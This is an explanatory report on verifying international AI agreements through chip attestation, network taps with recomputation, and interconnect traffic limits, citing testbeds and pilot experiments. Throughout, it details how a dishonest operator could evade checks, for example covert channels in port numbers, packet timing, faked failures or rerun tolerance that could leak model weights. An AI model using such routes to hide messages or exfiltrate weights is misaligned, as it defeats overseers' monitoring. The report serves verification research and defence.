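Suppose a treaty bans training on certain genetic sequences, and a company wants to show that its new model complies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines how the company's own servers could produce a workload certificate as evidence. The servers would need a secure boot that the company can't secretly disable, because everything else depends on the servers running system software that the verifier has approved.

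The company first declares that the job is training and identifies the memory locations and data packets that will hold the weights and the training data. It declares the code by loading it.

The system software then checks whether the declaration matches what the chips are doing. During training, chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, and the finished weights are the main output. If the memory the company labeled as weights plays no part in these exchanges, the declaration is probably false.

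The next step is to check the data for banned sequences. The system software could do this. If the verifier wants to keep its search method secret so that nobody can prepare data to get past it, the search could run in a TEE. The software could also sign a log of the data for a later search.

At the end, the chips sign the certificate, which could contain hashes of the code, the data and the finished weights, along with the result of the search. It would show that the model came from that code and data, and that the data passed the test. The company could give the certificate to a regulator without revealing the code, data or weights. When the company later deployed the model, the servers could attest to the hash of the weights, which should match the one in the certificate.

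A limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a presentation, describes a similar record for MindEye 2, a brain-imaging model. The tool's developers linked the steps of the model's production by their hashes and verified its benchmark results without repeating the work. However, they were demonstrating their own tool with a cooperative user, and a treaty would require certificates that an uncooperative user can't falsify or withhold.

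### Missing certificates and disguised data

A certificate covers only the machines that signed it. The company in the example could train a second model on banned data in another building, and its first certificate would still be genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats hidden clusters as a separate problem. One answer is to make chips that run only with permission, as in the licensing proposals, but inspectors would still have to find older chips and any factories making chips without this restriction.

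Within a known cluster, the verifier has ways to notice a missing certificate. Each chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 40 and the company has handed over 39, one is missing. The verifier could also compare the chip-hours covered by the certificates with the total available. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the certificates cover only 500,000, the company has to explain the rest, perhaps with repair records or evidence that the chips were idle.

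The company might also connect chips that don't run the approved system software to chips that do. To prevent this, the chips running the approved software could check certificates from every chip they exchange data with, and repeat the checks during the job in case somebody changes the connections.

False or disguised data are harder to deal with. A hash can prove that the company trained on exactly the file it declared, but not where the file came from or what its contents represent. A collection labeled as medical articles might be the output of another company's model. Banned sequences could be encoded to look harmless, and the weights of a forbidden model could leave the cluster disguised as ordinary results. A job can also generate new training data while it runs, so inspecting the files that enter the cluster isn't enough.

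*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved research problem how to work out, given trustworthy system software, what a job's code, weights and data really are, even if the developer has tried to obscure them. Solving this needs people who know what normal training code and data look like and what a developer could plausibly hide in them, and better chips would not replace that knowledge.

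### When the owner is the adversary

All these certificates depend on the owner being unable to extract a chip's secret key or interfere with its measurements. Chipmakers have had little commercial reason to guarantee this. Confidential computing's threat model, the list of attackers and attacks it is meant to resist, was designed for companies that rent servers. Those companies mostly worry about intruders, other customers and the software on the host machine. They have less reason to fear that a cloud company will attack its own servers in a laboratory, because it would lose its business if anyone found out. Protection against laboratory attacks would make every chip more expensive, and few buyers have asked for it, so the H100's security features don't cover physical attacks.

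In AI governance, the party under inspection owns the chip and can tamper with it for months without anyone noticing. A state might do this with official approval, so it would not be deterred by the risk to reputation that deters a cloud company.

The usual way of deciding whether hardware is trustworthy also becomes circular. The Trusted Computing Group says a cloud verifier's hardware policy covers questions such as whether an approved vendor made the device and whether it is in the expected data center. Cloud operators can answer these questions because they control the supply chain and the installation. Their customers can reasonably rely on the answers, but a regulator can't rely on an operator's records to find out whether that operator is cheating.

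*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted operators as an inherent difficulty of using AI chips to verify themselves. It also calls the track record of hardware security features mixed at best, since individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly bypassed those of leading companies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing’s Inconvenient Truth* (2026), whose author supports the technology, says that the technology's list of vulnerabilities grows every year and that the infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale.

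Engineers can often fix the flaws researchers find, so a long list of known flaws is not entirely bad news. The iPhone is an encouraging example because Apple has to protect it against some of its own users. In the early and middle 2010s, owners commonly broke its secure boot to install unauthorized software. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones with operating systems several years out of date.

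But Apple can correct a mistake in next year's phone, whereas a flaw in an AI chip's silicon lasts as long as the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could instead watch the existing chips with tamper-evident cameras or put them in sealed enclosures, but the evidence would then depend on the cameras and seals as well as the chip.

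### A testbed with separate builders and breakers

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations but probably could after five years of serious effort. Much of that effort would go into installing equipment in working data centers and finding out how it fails. Lucid Computing, which is developing location checks and power monitoring for AI chips, plans to start on a small scale with an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, described in its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The company has not named the institute or the project's funder and has published no results.

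The first configuration will add monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, while they do their normal work. It will test claims about where the chips are, how the operator is using them, and which model they have loaded.

The equipment includes a separate controller built on an FPGA (a reconfigurable chip). The controller starts before the main server, checks the other components' firmware and signs power readings. It also gives the server an identity that auditors can compare with the server's physical location. The CPUs and GPUs use their trusted execution environments (TEEs) to attest to the software and model they are running. A programmable network card limits traffic and records statistics about it without keeping the contents.

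Before running a job, the operator signs a manifest describing it. Another computer inside the cluster compares the manifest with all the other evidence and issues a receipt. Each receipt includes a hash of the previous one, so removing a receipt would break the chain.

Suppose the operator claims that the cluster ran only inference last month. The attestation reports might support this while the network card records far more traffic than the manifest allows. The mismatch would give an investigator a reason to look further, though it wouldn't prove that anyone was training a model. To make a false claim convincing, the operator would have to make all these sources agree, whereas a single certificate can be worthless if one key leaks.

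Lucid will build and repair the system, and the institute will direct the attacks on it. The institute will write the test plan without showing it to Lucid beforehand. The tests will include forged attestation reports, false power readings, hidden network channels and physical tampering. Before testing starts, both sides will agree on publication rules that require them to publish failures as well as successes.

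This arrangement addresses a weakness in the field. Lucid cites a status report by Amodo that rates adversarial testing among the least developed parts of AI verification. The institute also runs the cluster, so its testers should have the same access as a dishonest operator. However, they won't have a state's budget, so a system that withstands their attacks may not withstand a state's.

To meet its targets, the system must estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent of H100 benchmarks, detect unauthorized movement of the GPUs, and detect traffic above an approved limit. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find. With a 10 percent error, the system could expose an operator that hid half of its computation, but not one that exceeded a legal limit by 5 percent.

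Lucid Computing acknowledges that the system will not be good enough for a treaty. It can't monitor computers that lack the equipment, and it will measure and limit side channels but not eliminate them. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about 20 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Lucid calls the step from two servers to 100,000 chips unsolved, and says the hardest parts are the number of devices needed and making sure workers have installed each one correctly.

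### Firmware, server controllers and break-in tests

Firmware engineers would do much of the daily work of attestation. They write the code that measures each stage and keep the list of expected values up to date. If a server has ten components and each may run any of three approved firmware versions, there are 59,049 valid combinations. Engineers therefore need to record the components separately, so that the verifier can check each one against a list of three values. They also have to publish the new values before each update, or thousands of servers running approved firmware will fail attestation at once.

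Designing the separate controller requires engineers who know server management hardware. The board has to start first, work while the main computer is off and communicate with parts from many manufacturers. It also needs unusually careful testing because it can approve or reject every other component's firmware, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

The longer projects need chip designers and security engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for open-source, thoroughly reviewed designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, which chipmakers would then adopt. Several security experts interviewed for the paper favored a part of the chip that handles only security, since a simpler circuit is easier to protect. Nvidia's GPUs instead use a processor that also handles other tasks.

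A small security processor is also simple enough to verify formally. According to the University of Oxford, researchers verified CHERIoT-Ibex, a processor design related to the one in OpenTitan. Ray Lin, an undergraduate, started the work as a third-year project. The engineering company lowRISC later applied the same method to OpenTitan's own processor.

Hardware security testers may be the hardest people to recruit, because chipmakers rarely give them work. Academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that companies seldom ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. At the time, Nvidia had no bug bounty program to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Companies that do have one rarely pay more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. A laboratory would need sample chips, measuring equipment, months of skilled work and permission to publish,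 and that reward might not cover its costs.

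## Network taps and recomputation

Certificates and sealed enclosures both need a chip that stores a secret its owner can't extract. Network taps avoid this requirement by leaving the AI chips unchanged. They record the data entering and leaving a cluster, and a verifier later has a random sample of the recorded work rerun to check whether the declared computation produces the data the taps recorded.

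Much of the recent design work comes from Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a complete verification system for rival states. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks engineers to point out its mistakes.

### From a declaration to a rerun

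Suppose two states agree to use only AI models that have passed certain safety tests, and one of them has a data center that answers chatbot requests. That state, the prover, declares which models it runs there and on which machines.

Taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world compute a hash of each group of data packets. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and both sides record when each hash arrives. The prover keeps the data and a list of which hashes belong to which request.

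Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to deliver the matching questions and answers to a closed facility, along with the details needed to repeat the work. In Cankaya's design, the facility is a small group of computers inside the prover's data center, connected to the outside only through a few controlled links.

The computers first hash the delivered data. If the data are missing or the hash is wrong, the prover fails the check. Otherwise, the computers run the declared model on the same question and compare its answer with the recorded one. If the prover secretly used a different model, the answers will usually differ. Software then checks whether the work was allowed, and the facility releases a very short result, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

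### Why the hash comes first

As in attestation, a hash is a short code that identifies data without revealing them, because nobody can work backward from the code to the original. With a cryptographic hash function, finding two different inputs with the same hash is also practically impossible.

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that develops verification equipment, shows why this last property matters. CRC32 is a common code for detecting accidental errors. Amodo wrote one message transferring 1,000 to Alice and another transferring 9,000, then added a few characters of padding to each so that both had the same CRC32 code. A verifier relying on CRC32 couldn't tell which message had been sent.

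The tap sends each hash as the traffic passes, before anyone knows which records the verifier will choose. If the prover hashed its records only when the verifier asked for them, it could fabricate a harmless set first. Instead, it has to produce the exact data that were hashed or fail the check. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating prover would have to fool future checks as well as current ones.

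Although nobody can reverse a hash, a verifier could try to guess the data behind it. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model may have only about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, Cankaya and four colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess a plausible sequence of almost seven tokens within a month. They therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or computing each hash over many packets.

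### How many records to check

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of missing every false one is

(1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the records are false and the verifier makes 300 checks, the chance of missing every false record is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The chance of detection is therefore about 95 percent, as in the earlier example of chip inspections. If only 0.1 percent are false, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

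The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total number of records. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so checking 3,000 requests means rerunning about one in 5.7 million. However, 0.1 percent of a day's requests is still about 17 million. Sampling can catch a state that secretly uses an unapproved model on a large scale, but it would almost certainly miss one person asking an approved model for help with a weapon.

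The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If reruns detected only half of the false records they checked, the chance that 300 checks would expose none when 1 percent of records are false would rise from 5 to 22 percent.

Cankaya thinks sampling is enough because a state that cheats on a treaty wants to keep the cheating secret, and it fails as soon as one check detects it. An attacker who doesn't need secrecy can try again after every failure.

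Sampling covers only the traffic that passed a tap, so a cluster might do forbidden work and keep the results inside. The main reply is that if the checks confirm that the declared work kept the chips busy, little capacity is left for anything else. The verifier could also fill the machines' memory with random data and demand randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. A machine that was still storing something else would not have room for all the random data. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. Amodo has begun early experiments.

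### A gateway at the edge of the data center

The easiest place for a tap is where the data center connects to the outside world. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that 256 H100-class GPUs serving a chatbot produce about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token travels in a wrapper of about 250 bytes, so the total is 96 megabytes a second, or less than 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s). An ordinary network card can handle ten times as much.

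A tap that only copied this traffic would miss messages hidden in its technical details. For example, the sender can often freely choose each connection's port number. Choosing between 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit, which adds up to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The exact timing of packets can carry a message too.

The Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues propose therefore hashes the traffic and also cleans it. It overwrites the free fields with random numbers, holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Network security researchers call such a device an active warden.

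If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the prover's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1100, the result is 1010. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

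The rest of the design depends on passive optical splitters. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibers so that light entering one leaves through both. A splitter contains no electronics or software, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. One splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier's hashing chip sends out. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results agree. Each side relies on its own chips and uses the splitters to monitor the other's.

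### What the equipment would cost

The prover has to store everything the verifier might ask for. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data center with 100,000 GPUs that sends out 200 million tokens a second, each in a 200-byte message. A year of this traffic fills 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Enough 28-terabyte hard drives to hold it, at €500 each, would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. This estimate leaves out servers, electricity and spare copies, but it also assumes that the prover stores the whole wrapper around every token without compression, which an operator would have no good reason to do.

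The taps are cheaper. For a data center with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya estimates $885,000 in parts, even if outside traffic is 100 times the volume of the chatbot's answers. That is about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data center. Taps on the much faster links inside a data center would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the total. These figures exclude guards and the closed facility.

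### What engineers have built and measured

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp network traffic, partly because European rules require records that will stand up in legal disputes. Traders have reasons to hide what they do, but they don't own the exchange's network, whereas in AI verification the party being checked owns the building where the equipment is installed.

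The Secure Gateway Device exists as a design and a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits per second. A 100 gigabit per second link, a typical speed at the edge of a data center, is more than 2,500 times faster. Researchers at Rice University have used a reprogrammed network switch to build an active warden for links of that speed, but its users have to trust whoever controls it. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration of their own device in a few months, with one AI server, an FPGA-based gateway and a server to do the checking. They expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

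Amodo has tested hashing on a 400 Gbit/s link, a speed used between racks in AI data centers. One machine generated artificial traffic, and a server with a 32-core processor received and hashed it. The test measured whether the server could hash the traffic as fast as it arrived. It did not include an optical tap or anyone trying to cheat.

The result depended on packet size, because small packets require many more hashes. At the smallest size, a full 400 Gbit/s link carries about 595 million packets a second. None of the functions Amodo tested kept up with packets of 512 bytes or less. At 1,500 bytes, SipHash and AES-GMAC kept up with a nearly full link. BLAKE3 did so only at 9,000 bytes, a size that AI data centers often use for large transfers.

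SipHash and AES-GMAC use a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute or check the result. This suits a device that only the verifier controls. But in Cankaya's design, the prover also has to recompute every hash, so it would need the key too. BLAKE3 can work without a key but was the slowest of the three.

Amodo also tried a network card with its own processors, Nvidia's BlueField-3, hoping to avoid using a whole server. The card's encryption hardware reached only about 162 Gbit/s because each packet had to pass through the card's memory twice. Amodo concluded that ordinary processors can hash traffic at full speed, but that putting a server on every link is unlikely to be acceptable when a verifier wants to cover more than 10,000 links. It expects some schemes to need FPGAs or custom chips, and plans to build an FPGA prototype next.

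Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a more complete pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot is still under construction. It would be a more informative test than the hashing benchmark because the taps would have to record real AI work that somebody then repeats. Less is public about Ulyssean, a company founded in 2025. The startup investor Entrepreneur First says Ulyssean builds hardware and software for AI data centers.

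### When the same calculation gives different answers

Small differences in a model's output complicate recomputation. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) point out that the same neural network can give slightly different results on different hardware, and even in repeated runs on one GPU.

The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits of each number would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds many numbers, in an order that can depend on the software and on how many requests it is processing at once. A tiny difference in rounding can occasionally change which token the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice.

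This can change the rerun's output but doesn't affect the hash check, because the prover delivers the stored answer, whose hash has to match exactly. One option is to accept small differences and test statistically whether the declared model could plausibly have produced the answer. Amodo's pilot does this with a method called DiFR.

Any tolerance also gives a dishonest prover some freedom to choose among acceptable answers and hide data in the choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token with the best published checks. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out the weights of a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully busy and the prover controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues still expect this channel to be by far the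 largest remaining leak in their design.

The better reply is to make the rerun exact. Cankaya argues that the prover can do this by recording the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests a chip processed together). Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the extra record can be as small as one number per step. Software can then reproduce the original order of additions, even on a different kind of processor. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with a program not yet optimized for speed. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results whatever the batch size, apparently with little loss of speed. The problem therefore looks solvable for ordinary use of a model, but a treaty would need exact reruns to work on the largest models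 and across many different software systems.

### Faults that look like cheating

A verifier can't tell from a failed check alone whether the prover lied, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software produced a wrong result. If honest records failed one check in 1,000, a verifier making 300 checks a day would get a false alarm about every three days.

Cankaya warns that a cheat can exploit inspectors who routinely accept "malfunction" as an explanation, but that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every error as a violation. The proposed answer is to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are normal, and to agree on an investigation procedure in which the prover reveals more at each stage until both sides can tell an error from a deliberate violation. Nobody has yet worked out that procedure, and part of it is political.

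A prover could also send messages by faking failures, for example by choosing when to cut off an answer. Using failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day among 200,000 GPUs. Each failure could carry about 13 bits, so together they could carry roughly a kilobit a day, which is enough for a short message but far too little to steal a model. An unusually high failure rate would also be visible in the records.

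### Spying through the taps

The prover, in turn, worries that the verifier's equipment, which handles unencrypted traffic inside the prover's data center, including customers' conversations, might send some of that traffic back to the verifier.

Recomputing the hashes would reveal any extra data, but not a message hidden in slight changes to the light or in the timing of the signals. The prover therefore passes the verifier's signal through a converter, which turns it from light into electricity and back and sends it on with new timing. Since the prover could use this converter to alter the hashes, another splitter lets the verifier compare the converter's input with its output.

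The closed facility is harder to protect because the verifier's computer there works directly on model weights and private data. Cankaya would use at least three computers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They all receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves unless their outputs agree. The verifier's requests enter through a one-way optical link. A malicious computer could still signal one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults. Even a few leaked bits might matter here, but the facility could be as small as three racks, which makes strict guarding more practical than at a whole data center.

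Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the facility unnecessary. They let a prover show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. Researchers have produced such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model processing 2,048 tokens. It took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU, so three GPUs could supply more than 300 daily checks. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long. That is already affordable, but current proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't reproduce the rounding in an AI chip's original calculation. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan for now.

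### Links inside and between data centers

A tap at the edge of a data center works best for inference, because the questions and answers have to pass it. During training, most of the traffic stays inside the data center. Google's groups of AI chips can contain more than 9,000 processors, so a large training run might finish without sending any traffic through a tap between groups.

The internal links between chips carry so much data that Cankaya expects taps on them to record only random samples of the traffic. Many of the shortest links are copper cables, which need active electronics to copy the signal because a glass splitter can't. Tapping them would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters, and manufacturing couldn't begin for at least a year. Manufacturers are also connecting more chips within a single rack by copper, which optical taps can't monitor.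 Another approach is to cap the traffic between groups of chips, though this has its own weaknesses.

Training spread over several data centers is harder to monitor because the links between sites carry far more data than chatbot traffic, and guards can't watch hundreds of kilometers of cable. One possible answer is to make each data center account separately for everything it sends and receives, without recording all the traffic between them. The problem may become less common if single data centers grow large enough for the biggest training runs, or more common if the startups' methods for training across continents come to work for larger models.

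Data could also bypass the taps, for instance by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding, filters and jammers could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a short answer from a forbidden model would take only seconds.

### The dispute over trusted chips

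This approach and the designs in the previous two sections differ mainly on whether rival states can ever trust the same chip. A guarantee processor or an attestation key is useful only if the verifier believes the chip's reports and the owner believes the chip has no back door. Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to the search for a chip that both can trust.

There is good evidence for this pessimism. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding circuits or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

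The two camps differ less than this suggests. Petrie and Aarne's majority vote among three guarantee processors also avoids dependence on any one chip. Cankaya's system still requires each state to trust its own chips, and both states to trust the splitters, cables and guards. It also relies on other methods to find undeclared data centers.

Taps need much more physical access than attestation does. Guards, cameras and sensors have to watch the building, its visitors and its cabling continuously, because one unmonitored cable would defeat the system. Attestation could in principle work remotely, and a good enclosure would need only occasional inspections. But the designers of guarantee processors expect early versions to need inspectors too, so for the next few years both approaches may need physical access, with taps needing more.

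Taps are easier to install than enclosures or new security circuits. Engineers can add them to existing data centers, and a data center has far fewer outside cables than chips. Enclosures have to surround every chip or rack, carry away its heat and survive years of repairs, while new security circuits can only be added with a new generation of chips. However, taps require a large archive and a second set of computers for the reruns.

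The two approaches also put secrets at risk in different ways. An attested chip can keep the data inside the chip and issue only a certificate, but someone who steals its key can forge certificates, possibly without anyone noticing. Taps leave no equivalent key for the prover to steal from its own AI chips, but they require the prover to keep an archive of customers' conversations that it might otherwise delete, and to let a rival's computer process samples of them. Privacy laws in some countries may not allow storing conversations that long.

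Taps look like the better first choice for an agreement between states that already accept inspectors, because engineers can install them soon and neither side has to trust the other's chips. They are of little use against smugglers, who would not let inspectors guard the cables. A verifier can use both taps and on-chip mechanisms, and a false report would then have to agree with two independent sources.

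### Optics, fast circuits and comparisons

Optical engineers have to find out how much light a tap can divert from a link. A splitter weakens the signal that continues to the receiver, and the fastest links have little signal to spare. Amodo is investigating whether passive splitters work under realistic conditions at these speeds. If they don't, taps inside data centers may need amplifiers or new transceivers, and verifiers might have to rely mostly on taps at the edge.

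Building the hashing device requires engineers who design high-speed digital circuits. An FPGA has to separate each packet's contents from its headers and hash them without missing anything. Cankaya estimates that this would take less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA at 400 Gbit/s. It is harder to keep the circuit so small and fixed that outsiders can inspect it or prove mathematically that it does nothing else. Nobody has yet built an active warden directly into FPGA circuits, and Cankaya lists building one among the projects that engineers could start immediately.

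Reliability engineers are also needed because an active tap carries the live traffic. A failed tap could cut a group of GPUs off from its customers, and a group of 256 can earn about $100,000 a day, according to Cankaya. Radio and power engineers would design the jammers and filters, preferably from cheap electronics that can be mass-produced. Network engineers have to decide exactly which bytes to hash, because the prover must be able to reproduce them later. Amodo considers this choice the most important open question.

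Machine-learning skill matters most after the data reach the closed facility. Someone has to know which settings affect a model's output, write the software that repeats the calculation, and decide how large a difference in the results is suspicious. Judging whether an answer broke a usage rule also requires people who understand models, especially if another AI model does the first screening and a cheat tries to mislead it. According to Lucid Computing, the algorithms for recomputation have advanced significantly, but almost everything needed to turn them into a working system has not, including the security of the servers that do the reruns.

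## Telling training from inference by traffic, power and chip readings

Recomputation can show which model a cluster ran, but some agreements would need much less information. If states agreed to stop training large new models but kept using their existing ones, a verifier would mainly need to know whether a cluster was training a model or answering users. Amodo lists this as an example of a claim that verification equipment could check. Training and inference differ in how much data the chips exchange, how much power they draw and what their built-in counters record. A verifier can measure all of this without seeing the data or the weights.

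### Why training produces more traffic

Developers speed up training by running many copies of a model at once, each on a different batch of text. In each step, a copy makes predictions about its text (the forward pass), then works backward from its errors to calculate gradients, which indicate how each weight should change (the backward pass). The copies have to exchange and combine their gradients before the next step, or their weights would diverge.

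Answering users requires only the forward pass. An operator may run hundreds of copies of a chatbot, but each copy answers independently, so it only has to receive users' questions and send back answers.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the size of the gap for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Training produces one gradient per weight. At 2 bytes each, a full set takes up

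671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.34 terabytes (TB)

A group of chips holding one copy of the model has to send and receive roughly this much in every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the group sends more than 10^11 bytes a second. For inference, they assumed a rack of 72 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens a second at 2 bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 million bytes per second

Training therefore needs nearly 100,000 times as much traffic.

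The 2 bytes cover only the token itself. For a chatbot that sends tokens one at a time, Cankaya estimated about 250 bytes per token, nearly all of it overhead. At that size, the 72 chips would send 180 million bytes a second, and the gap would shrink to about 750-fold, which is still large. But an operator under a strict limit would have to send tokens in batches.

The gap in traffic also exists only between copies of a model. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so dozens or hundreds of chips may share one copy and exchange data constantly, during inference as well as training. *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, describes training traffic as bulk transfers that the chips make in step with one another. Its proposed tests for inference include moving a conversation's saved intermediate results between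 machines and sending tokens to machines that hold different parts of a model.

An interconnect limit caps how fast groups of AI chips can exchange data, so each group has to be large enough to hold a whole copy of the model. RAND researchers introduced the idea in 2024 and called it a "fixed set". The chips in a group have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else, so the group can serve users at full speed but can't efficiently join other groups in a training run.

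### An experiment with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this in July 2026, in a research training program, under the supervision of a member of MIRI's governance team. They rented two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. Every 15 seconds, a small program on each server sent the traffic volume to a database that could raise an alert.

For the training runs, they further trained two existing language models, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and a small Mixtral model, which uses only part of its network for each token. For inference, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote answers of up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a third model generated five-second videos.

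| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Text answers | about 10 KB/s on average |

Video generation caused less traffic than image generation because the chips needed longer to compute each video.

Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB/s. One of their ordinary training runs moved more than 10 TB between the servers at about 2 GB/s, which took around an hour and a half. At 1 MB/s, the same transfer would take almost four months.

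Chips exchange gradients in bursts that last milliseconds, so the monitoring, which took a reading every 15 seconds, gave only a rough picture of the traffic and could miss a short burst. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found it more reliable to watch total traffic, and set a second alert for more than 2 GB in an hour. A hard limit avoids this problem because it slows the traffic whether or not anyone takes a reading.

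Image generation came closest to the 1 MB/s limit. Its traffic peaked at 700 KB/s with one request every two seconds, so twice as many requests would probably have exceeded the limit. A steady 700 KB/s would also add up to 2 GB in 48 minutes, so a busy image service could set off the hourly alert without reaching 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend adjusting the limit to the number of requests and the size of the content. They chose their own thresholds largely by looking at graphs and would like a way to calculate limits without first running every kind of workload.

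Loading a model broke the limit even in permitted use, because the weights have to reach the chips before a server can answer anything. The Llama 2 weights occupy 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. A verifier could allow occasional bursts or judge the total traffic over a longer period. The weights could also go first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before sending them on. Loading can be distinguished from training because the data flow in only one direction.

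Sarbakysh and Moskvin also ran a published training method that needs little communication. It cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the remaining traffic came in bursts at least 150 times over the limit, and the alert detected them. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one method in its basic form. Newer methods, which they did not test, may communicate even less.

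### What a traffic limit misses

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable", because the monitoring program runs on the prover's servers and the prover controls everything it reports. The program also monitored only the connections used in the experiment. In a real agreement, the prover would have to show that the monitoring covered every link and that nobody had altered the readings.

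Another weakness is that the limit targets pretraining, in which every weight can change at every step. Reinforcement learning is largely inference, because the model makes many attempts at a task before a smaller amount of conventional training. Methods that adjust only a small share of the weights also produce less traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left both for later work. A limit that stopped only pretraining could still let existing models improve a great deal.

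A limit also can't stop training that fits inside a single group of chips, and it can't be used to distinguish one model's inference from another's, though recomputation can. Data might leave by a route that the limiter doesn't cover. A developer could accept the limit and train for longer, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a reasonable limit would make training about 100 times slower, so a run that normally takes a month would take more than eight years.

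Engineers could install software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, without buying equipment or changing the AI software. The readings reveal little about customers or models, and politicians can understand them without technical training. Companies could therefore adopt the limits before any law or treaty required them, and outsiders could take over the checking later.

### Moving the limit into the network hardware

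A stronger version would put the limiter in a device that the server's operating system doesn't control. One candidate is the data processing unit (DPU), which Amodo describes as a programmable network processor with its own memory and circuits for tasks such as encryption. Amodo has built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays, the drawers in a rack that each hold a few chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this work a success but give no measurements from it.

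Limiting traffic should be easier for a DPU than hashing it, because a limiter only has to count packets and delay them. Amodo's BlueField-3 card could not hash traffic at full speed.

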